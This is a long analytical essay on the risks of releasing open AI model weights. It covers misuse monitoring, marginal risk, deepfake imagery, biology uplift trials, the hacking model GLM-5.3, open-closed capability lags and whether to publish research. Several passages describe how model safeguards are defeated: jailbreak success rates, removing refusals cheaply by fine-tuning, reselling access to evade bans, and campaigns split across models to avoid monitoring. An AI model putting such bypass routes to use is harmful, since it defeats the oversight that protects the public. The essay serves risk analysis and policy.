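They could also use a different model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed. In February 2026 the company added that such groups may use different models for different parts of their work (OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*). A developer that monitors its own service may therefore see only part of a campaign. If the group does the most incriminating work on a private copy of an open model, no developer sees it.

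All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which decides which cases to publish and can't count the campaigns it missed. It is good evidence that monitoring can expose misuse, but it doesn't show what share of misuse monitoring finds or how much it prevents.

### How closed models fail

Closed models also give harmful answers. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts, although some kinds of attack were becoming less successful. NPR reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and to make fake sexual images of children. Fine-tuning services are another weakness. *TamperBench* cites research in which harmful training data passed companies' checks on customers' files.

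The developer can do something about these failures, unlike the loss of refusals in an open model. An attacker who tricks a closed model leaves a record on the developer's servers, and the developer can close the account or change the model the next day, though the attacker may then find another trick. An attacker who has removed the refusals from an open model can keep the altered copy for good.

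A customer with an approved account can resell access to a closed model by sending requests on behalf of people the developer would have rejected. The developer sees only the approved customer's name. A ban closes that account, but the buyers can look for another seller. Identity checks and bans therefore make misuse more expensive and less reliable, but not impossible.

Thieves could also take the weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights, but they warn that data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A stolen closed model could be more dangerous than one prepared for release. A developer that expects to keep control has less reason to leave dangerous material out of training, and the stolen weights wouldn't include the developer's filters or monitoring.

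Restrictions on closed models also hinder people who mean no harm, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July break-in. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, a doctoral student at Cambridge told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that it is much harder to get for academic research on attacks. A developer can correct these mistakes too, if it cares enough about the people it has turned away.

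### Why a mistaken release costs more

Tse and colleagues call the release of weights "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once they are out. The consequences of a release also cross borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open weights as a shared international problem.

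Suppose a developer can publish a model now or first spend three months on tests that would reveal any serious danger. The developer thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would do 1,000 units of harm. If the model is safe, the public gains 5 units of benefit for every month it is available. With these invented numbers, publishing now risks an expected 20 units of harm (2% of 1,000), while waiting forgoes an expected 14.7 units of benefit (98% of 15). The developer should therefore wait, even though the model is 98% likely to be safe.

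Suppose the developer could instead offer the model through its own service, with the same benefit to the public, and switch it off after the first 100 units of harm. The expected harm from launching now would be only 2 units, so it would be better not to wait. The chance of danger is the same in both cases, but waiting is worthwhile for the open release because the developer can't stop the harm once it begins.

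Supporters of quick release can reply that lost time is irreversible too. If the model could help a hospital diagnose patients this spring, publishing it in the summer is too late for those patients. In the example, raising the monthly benefit from 5 units to 8 raises the loss from waiting to 23.5 units, and the developer should publish now. Tests can also miss the danger, in which case the delay achieves nothing, and a cautious developer can always think of one more test. Irreversibility is a good reason to test before publishing, as the Chinese company Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, but it doesn't justify waiting forever.

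Another reply is that rivals will publish anyway. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. Seven of the ten most used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models.

This reply is weakened by the fact that a rival's model would help honest users as well as criminals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival immediately publishes a model that is just as useful and, if the first developer's model is dangerous, just as dangerous. Waiting would then prevent only 10 units of expected harm, but it would also forgo only about 7.4 units of benefit, so the developer should still wait. The rival changes the answer only if its model is a better substitute for criminals than for everyone else, or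 if it matters who supplies the model. Hedlin's case for American open models depends on the second condition. Developers might also all publish because each expects another to do so, in which case the prediction would come true only because they all believed it.

Stoica is probably right that no single company can keep an ability scarce for long. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Delay mainly gives hospitals, banks and governments time to protect themselves, so its value depends on whether they use that time.

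### Who still has some control

Bernardi and colleagues separate the release of a model from the later stages of harm, in which somebody uses the model, the use succeeds, and the damage spreads. People other than the developer can intervene at each stage. Suppose a gang uses an open model to write emails that trick hospital staff into giving up their passwords. The threat of prosecution might deter the gang, an email provider might block the messages, and the hospital might limit what one stolen password can open. If these measures fail, good backups would help the hospital recover.

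Some of these measures work whichever model the criminals use. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company's investigation of a scam operation in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging service can look for accounts that behave like scammers without knowing what wrote their messages. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends. Screening can work because a person with a design for a virus still has to make the virus.

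Distributors and hosts can act more directly on the model. Hugging Face can remove versions altered for harmful purposes, though it may struggle to tell these from versions meant for security research. A company that runs open models for customers can filter their requests and check their identities. Neither can do much about copies elsewhere. In January 2026, Vicens reported in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that thousands of servers were running open models outside the major platforms' security controls. Researchers found hundreds of cases in which the guardrails had been removed. They also warned that criminals could take over these servers, so finding one might not reveal who was misusing the model.

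The law reaches further than any one company, but it is usually enforced after the harm and has little effect on a foreign government's own operatives. Releasing a model's weights ends the developer's control over it, but hosts, platforms, distributors and the law can still restrict some misuse.

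## How much harm open weights add

Some of the misuse that follows the release of a model's weights would have happened anyway. A fraudster who writes fake invoices with an open model might otherwise have used a closed one, an older open one, or a template from the web. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do without it. As a formula:

> marginal risk = (expected harm with the release − expected harm without it) − harm that defenders prevent by using the release

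Expected harm is the sum of the sizes of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. The two terms in brackets leave out what defenders do with the new model, because the last term counts it. If the answer is negative, the release makes people safer.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose online fraud causes 100 units of harm a month. A new open model would raise this to 130, but banks using the same model would prevent 12. The release then adds 18 units a month, or 432 over two years. Now suppose an equally capable open model will reach the public in four months whatever this developer does. From the fifth month, fraudsters would have had an equivalent anyway, so the release is responsible only for the harm added in the first four months. Its marginal risk falls to 72 units, a sixth of the first figure.

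The added harm in that calculation is the same every month, but a new ability probably does most damage before people have adjusted to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release adds 30 units of harm a month for four months and 10 a month after that. Publishing today adds 320 units over two years. If instead a rival's model arrives in four months and the banks are unprepared, it adds 280 units by the same date, so publishing today does 40 units more harm. If the banks spend those four months preparing, the rival's model adds 10 units a month from the start, or 200 in all. Publishing today then does 120 units more harm, three times the difference when the banks don't prepare.

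The argument that others will publish anyway also requires the other model to be a real substitute. A closed model with good safeguards isn't one, and neither is an open model that costs ten times as much to run.

### Six steps and a moving baseline

Nobody has reliable figures to put into the formula, so in practice people estimate marginal risk by argument. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps that a complete argument should cover for any one kind of misuse:

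1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One had shown that open language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. This covers part of the first step, but the same information was on the web, so the study couldn't show that the models had added anything. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study may still be right.

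The result of the fourth step depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. It may add a lot of harm compared with a search engine, but almost nothing compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to get round. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming in this comparison that closed models are safe. They also say that their steps can't settle whether to release a model, because the steps leave out the benefits of release and any unforeseen dangers.

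A more serious objection is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose ten developers publish models one after another, and each model raises some harm by 7% over the previous level. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release added little, but together they have almost doubled the harm. The test compares each release with a world that already contains the earlier ones, so the baseline rises every time.

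A developer controls only its own release, so it can fairly judge its conduct by comparing that release with what is already available. A government deciding how to treat open models in general affects the whole series of releases, so it should compare their combined effect with conditions at a fixed date, such as the start of 2023. A fixed baseline also has a flaw, because people adapt to old threats and the harm from early releases may have faded. The estimated harm from the same model can differ greatly between the two baselines, as it does for image generators.

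### Sexual imagery

People made fake sexual images of others long before generative AI. Kapoor and colleagues mention Photoshop and a Telegram bot that, according to research from 2020, people used to generate more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models then made it possible to fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share it for people with no technical skill to use. Many of these models run on a laptop or even a phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. By early 2024 there had been several incidents with clear victims, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

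In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site, and identified almost 35,000 downloadable models that people had adapted to depict identifiable individuals. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the models, 96% targeted women, and the targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

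Download counts don't measure how many images were made or how many people made them, since one person may download many models. Some of the models may not have produced anything sexual, though many had descriptions that signalled that purpose. This is still about as direct as evidence of marginal risk gets, because these models are made to depict real people, which a closed service can refuse to do.

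The evidence on AI-generated child sexual abuse material is alarming but harder to attribute to open models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material and has it taken down, said in January 2026 that its analysts had found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. About 65% were in the most severe category under British law. The foundation had warned in 2023 that offenders were using open models on their own computers, where no company could detect them. But it isn't clear from the count which models made the videos, and some of the increase may come from analysts looking harder.

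At about the same time, a closed service caused one of the largest known episodes of this kind. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok often posted the results publicly. Extrapolating from a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited the feature to paying customers and then, in mid-January, said it had blocked such edits of real people.

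X controlled Grok throughout but didn't use that control well. The scandal therefore counts against any claim that closed models are safe by default. It also temporarily reduced the risk that open image models added, since anyone with an X account could get similar pictures more easily. But once governments and the public objected, X could change Grok for every user within days. Nobody can do that to the open models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. The marginal risk of open models therefore rises as closed services improve their safeguards, because open models become the only way to get the pictures.

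A new open image model that is no better than its predecessors probably adds little harm today, because the old ones still work. But open image models as a group have added a great deal compared with the world before 2022. Developers of video models are in a different position because realistic video is newer, and the first good open models may add much more harm than later ones. The most promising defences apply after a model is released. Kapoor and colleagues think sites could crack down on models built to depict particular people, and social networks could remove the images.

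### Biology

For biological weapons, there are no incidents to count, so the evidence comes from tests. The possible harm is so large that even a small change in probability matters. As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people is 1 in 10,000, and open models raise it to 1.4 in 10,000. That increase would add 40 expected deaths a year, although in most years there would be no attack and the models would look harmless.

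Early research found little effect. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which using a language model didn't significantly improve people's access to the relevant information compared with using the Internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to an attack, since an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work.

For its August 2025 tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI first fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below the level the company calls "High" capability. The paper also reports that, compared with other open models, the altered gpt-oss might have increased biological capabilities slightly but didn't substantially advance what was already available.

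The method is good because it measures the model that criminals might end up with. It also addresses the fourth step by testing the alternatives. But the second comparison uses a moving baseline, so gpt-oss added little partly because other developers had already published strong models. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and a test on a computer can't show whether someone would succeed in a laboratory.

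The results are also dated. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, as a precaution. If open models follow closed ones by less than a year, some have probably reached a similar level since. The reassuring result for gpt-oss does not cover those later models.

Two studies from February 2026 tested how much language models help novices, and their results appear to conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the Internet, and they beat experts on most of the tests that had an expert comparison. Almost 90% said they had little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

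*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to work with or without models for eight weeks, on tasks chosen to represent steps in a demanding piece of virology. Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the main sequence, far too few to detect a modest effect on completion. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

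The most likely explanation for the difference is that models help a lot with answering questions but much less with handling equipment and noticing mistakes. This supports the older view that laboratory skill is a large part of the obstacle. The reassurance is limited, though, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and its range of estimates includes a more than twofold improvement.

Neither study measured what open weights add, because participants could get help from closed services. If their safeguards were as easy to get round as the novices reported, an open model of equal ability would have added little in 2025. Closed developers have since had reason to tighten their safeguards in biology, and the more they succeed, the more it matters what open models can do. Amodei's point about slow vaccines also means that defenders gain less from open models in biology than in software.

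### Cyberattacks and GLM-5.3

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues considered the use of open models to find security flaws in software and judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded this way. Attackers already had automated tools, and defenders could use open models to find and fix flaws in their own systems first. They said their judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

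GLM-5.3 cast doubt on those assumptions. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced the model on 14 August 2026. It had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, beating two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it ranked behind only those two.

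Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. According to Baptista and Chen's news report on the launch, it argued that open-source software developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not just a few closed-model companies. The Stack reports a recent example of defensive use, in which Hugging Face used the previous version, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in of July 2026. Z.ai also said that it had added several safeguards, including screening requests, monitoring, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these, only the refusals are in the weights that people download.

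In an assessment published on 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability.

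*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second test of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, scored zero on the second test, and Anthropic interprets this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. An Anthropic researcher also left GLM-5.3 working for a day on a copy of a popular browser. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, it found several previously unknown flaws and turned them into a working attack.

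The 410 are attempts, not separate tasks. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, lists 41 tasks in ExploitBench, which would mean ten attempts at each. The success rates are about 12% and 14%, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much by chance. So the results support Anthropic's view that the models are close, but they don't show which is better. Even a 12% success rate matters, because an attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once.

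Anthropic also found that, in simulated tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the attacks, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. Attackers can defeat Claude's safeguards in other ways, such as by buying resold access. The exact percentages for GLM-5.3 also matter less because removing its refusals altogether would cost only about $1,200, according to Vonk. The tests mostly show that even people unwilling to do that would meet little resistance.

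The finding about ability has better independent support. Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These attacks are a more realistic test than building a single exploit, and the model failed most of them.

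#### Where the damage was

None of these tests measured harm to anyone. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at Ai2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, made this point in a post on 6 October and wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available to download. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He expected more security incidents in that case, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends. In his view, people who had warned of catastrophe had made a testable prediction and were "set up to be wrong". *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) likewise reported no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model by that date.

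Lambert is right that warnings should be tested, and that a month of widespread access without a visible disaster is some evidence against the most frightening predictions. It is weaker evidence about ordinary crime, because a substantial rise in attacks could easily have been invisible on 6 October. Attackers don't usually announce which model they used, and Z.ai has no way of knowing. Victims may take months to discover a break-in, and some never disclose it.

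His claim about April has a different problem, because by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and had found over 10,000 flaws with it. The calm in September came after that head start, so it isn't evidence of what would have happened without one. In the invented example, the head start gives the banks time to prepare before a rival's model arrives.

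So many critical flaws in widely used software came to light in October that people began calling it "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and he gave more credit to those who had predicted, without exaggerating, a new period of instability. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have had to get victims to visit a prepared website.

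A rise in discovered flaws doesn't necessarily mean a rise in harm, because defenders were searching too, and a flaw they find and fix is a gain. Lambert took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign of "the system working". That reading is generous, but the reports are at least consistent with the flaws being repaired before most attackers could use them.

More direct evidence came on 24 November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes how attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said that the attacks were of familiar kinds but faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly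 all of those it had seen.

The timing fits GLM-5.3, whose weights came out at the end of August, but open models were only one of the two sources of AI assistance the centre named. Open weights added convenience and a lower price if criminals who use them could switch to resold access at little extra cost, but they added much more if resold access is scarce or unreliable. No published figures show which is true.

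The evidence on GLM-5.3 so far fits Lambert's description of an acceleration better than it fits a catastrophe, but an acceleration of cybercrime is still a serious harm. The low rating from 2024 no longer holds, because there is now good evidence that open models can build attacks and that attackers use them. The benefit to defenders is just as uncertain. Hugging Face's investigation is a real example, and small security teams may have used GLM-5.3 to fix many flaws that no report mentions. The National Cyber Security Centre's finding about good practice suggests that the added harm falls mainly on organisations that haven't done the basics, such as a hospital that is slow to install updates. Using an open model to find flaws would help such a hospital little if it has no one to fix them.

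### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers have tried to measure the lag between closed and open models, which was four months in the invented example. They take an open model's score on a test and look up when the best closed models first reached it. The lag matters because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models some time to prepare before anyone can download the same ability.

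In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI published Barry's estimates in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability on 3 December. Mozilla had measured it in September, using the length of the tasks that models can complete.

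| Estimate | What it compares | Best open model tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks on a network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task completed | Several, by fitting a trend | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General benchmark scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

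Part of the difference comes from which ability is measured. Raschka's figure of about three months is for general ability, and a model can be good at writing and programming without being equally good at hacking. Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so the 93-day figure doesn't necessarily apply to attacks.

Results within hacking also depend on the kind of test. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and CAISI also put its hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6, one of those models. AISI's longer test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with an older Claude model. AISI has less confidence in this result because it has fewer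 long tests than short ones. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep to a long plan.

Closed models don't improve at a steady rate, so open models' lag behind them varies. AISI found that the lag narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months, but GLM-5.2 matched closed models released before Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat those advances. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to it on Anthropic's two tests. Barry's index, which combines more tests, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. If that lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model's overall score matches those of closed models from January or February. So GLM-5.3 seems to be better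 at building attacks than at hacking as a whole, and a defender who worries mainly about new exploits has less time than the index suggests.

General estimates also depend on the choice of benchmark. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line on one popular index, which showed open models catching up completely on 3 December. He didn't believe it, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka still found a lag of 93 days. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, explain that every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once most good models score near the top of an old test, the gap on it shrinks whether or not the models have become equally useful.

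The lag also depends on whose open models are counted. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, an American model, 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A criminal can download either model, so the shorter lag is the one that matters for misuse.

Models of equal ability can cost different amounts to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Someone with $850 could run about ten attempts with the Claude models or 700 with DeepSeek's. For attacks that work by trying many targets, an open model that is months behind may therefore add more harm than its score suggests, which fits what the National Cyber Security Centre saw in the autumn. AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

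A reasonable estimate is that a new hacking ability in closed models reaches open-weight models after four to seven months. That is the right figure for a company such as Anthropic if it is considering whether to publish its best model's weights, because it shows how much sooner criminals would have the ability. Z.ai's release should instead be compared with the next open model of similar ability. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about ten weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is as useful to attackers, Z.ai gave them the ability about ten weeks early, and the added harm is whatever they could do in that time to organisations that weren't ready.

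## Whether to publish methods and findings

When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, it gave attackers a finished tool. A developer can instead keep the weights private and publish a paper on how it trained such a model, or on a weakness it found in a common safeguard. Readers then have to train the model or exploit the weakness themselves, which might take an afternoon or cost a hundred million dollars. Publishing knowledge usually spreads dangerous abilities more slowly than publishing weights, but a developer can't undo either one.

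Scientists have a strong custom of sharing what they find. The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1942 that discoverers earn recognition for their results but don't own them, and that secrecy breaks the rules of science. AI has gained a great deal from this custom. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the architecture behind almost all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

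Cryptographers have another argument for openness. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Sooner or later the enemy will capture a manual or bribe a clerk, and an army can change a key in minutes but can't quickly replace a system that thousands of people use.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits some parts of AI better than others. A closed developer can treat its weights and passwords as the key and tell the public in general terms how it guards them. A filter that blocks harmful requests usually has no key, and knowing how it works helps people get past it. Such a filter is badly designed by Kerckhoffs's standard, but the principle is advice about how to design a system, and it doesn't imply that publishing the details of a weak filter makes anyone safer. The principle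 is even less relevant to a paper about training a model to hack, which describes no defence.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave a name to the worry about such papers. An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom thought people easily overlook these hazards because they are often subtler than physical threats.

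Bostrom calls the genetic sequence of a lethal virus a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. An idea hazard needs no details, since just the idea that something is possible can lead a competent person to work on it. An attention hazard arises when people draw attention to something already known. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. So an author who warns of a danger but leaves out the technical details can still create an idea hazard or an attention hazard.

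The definition is very broad. A train timetable could help a murderer, so calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to withhold it.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term, but the long-term effects looked more complicated. Openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for both present and future generations, but openness about code, science and perhaps capabilities could make the race to build advanced AI more competitive.

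Suppose the leading developer is a year ahead of its rivals and needs six months to make a new system safe. It can do the safety work and still finish first. If publishing its methods has cut its lead to two months, it can't, and the winner will probably be whoever skips the safety work. Publishing a paper could therefore be dangerous even if nobody misuses it. This argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. If the leader is reckless and a rival is careful, helping the rival catch up might be an improvement.

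### Who gains more from a paper

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research does more to help people misuse it than to help others prevent that misuse. They left out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so research that mainly helps people misuse it could still be worth publishing.

A paper adds little to attackers' power if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from each other anyway. It also adds little if they don't read research, can't follow it, or lack the money or skills to use it. The people who gain most can use an idea but couldn't have come up with it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a publication. A new insight mainly helps a strong laboratory that was already close to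 it, code helps weaker programmers, and model weights help people who couldn't have afforded the training.

Likewise, defenders benefit from publication only if they didn't already have the knowledge and can use it. The benefit also depends on how many more people will work on a solution as a result, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Researchers often defend publishing a risky paper by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defense and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their rule prevents a situation in which ten developers each add a little harm and use the others as an excuse. But it demands a lot of a researcher who knows that the field won't follow it, since they may give up credit for the work without preventing any harm.

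The table applies their questions to three discoveries.

| | A flaw in a program | A way to clone voices | A way to design viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Some governments might; most fraudsters wouldn't | Very few could work it out |
| What else do they need? | Sometimes nothing, if working attack code is public | A recording of the person and a plausible story | A laboratory, materials and practical skill |
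| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Only partial ones, such as calling back to check | Sometimes a vaccine, sometimes nothing |
| How easily does the defence spread? | Automatic updates carry it to most users | People and companies must change their habits | Health services must reach whole populations |

The case for publication is strongest for software flaws, provided that the researcher first gives the program's maker time to write a patch. Even this case assumes that somebody is free to write the patch, which was less certain during the flood of critical flaws in October 2026.

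Voice cloning is a harder case. In 2019 criminals used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone and trick a company into sending them money. They exploited people's ability to recognise each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. A program might detect cloned voices, but using it widely could mean monitoring everyone's calls and sometimes flagging real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade the detector. Warning defenders about voice cloning is still useful, because a company can require staff to call back before they send money, but defenders need the warning much more than the method.

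The virus method has the weakest case for full publication. Knowing how to make a pathogen may not help anyone protect people from it. There is still no vaccine against HIV, for example. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about nuclear research, where the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. The trial with novices suggested that the need for laboratory skill offers some protection. It reduces the number of people who could use the paper, but the most capable people still could.

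Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason that AI imitates people, so its misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are slow and hard to change. This reasoning fits the fake voices and fake news that worried researchers in 2020, but it applies less well to models that break into software, because defenders can write patches. Researchers therefore have to consider what an attack exploits to judge how well the lessons of software security apply to their work.

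Customs from one field can mislead people in another. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called this irresponsible, because the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system in each building.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published a paper about it, but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It then published progressively larger versions.

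| Date in 2019 | Number of weights | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The research paper and sample texts |
| May | 355 million | A collection of GPT-2's outputs, for research on detection |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text and a final report |

OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, and its critics drew on the same field. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code because they argued that defenders need to study the attack. For several months, though, they gave the larger model weights only to researchers who asked. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that models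 like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that such models were dangerous and that the danger was a reason for openness.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, trained their own copy of the full-sized model with about $50,000 worth of computing. They published it in August, more than two months before OpenAI published the original. They wanted to show that withholding the weights was futile, and they did at least show that it couldn't work for long once a paper had explained the method and training cost so little. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

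Ideas borrowed from software misled both sides. Waiting a month makes sense while a program's maker writes a patch, but nobody was writing a patch for fake news. The nearest equivalent was automatic detection, and Grover could detect much of its own writing. But when Zellers and colleagues discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

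OpenAI's follow-up, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, though outside researchers showed that people could fine-tune it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a survey, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version.

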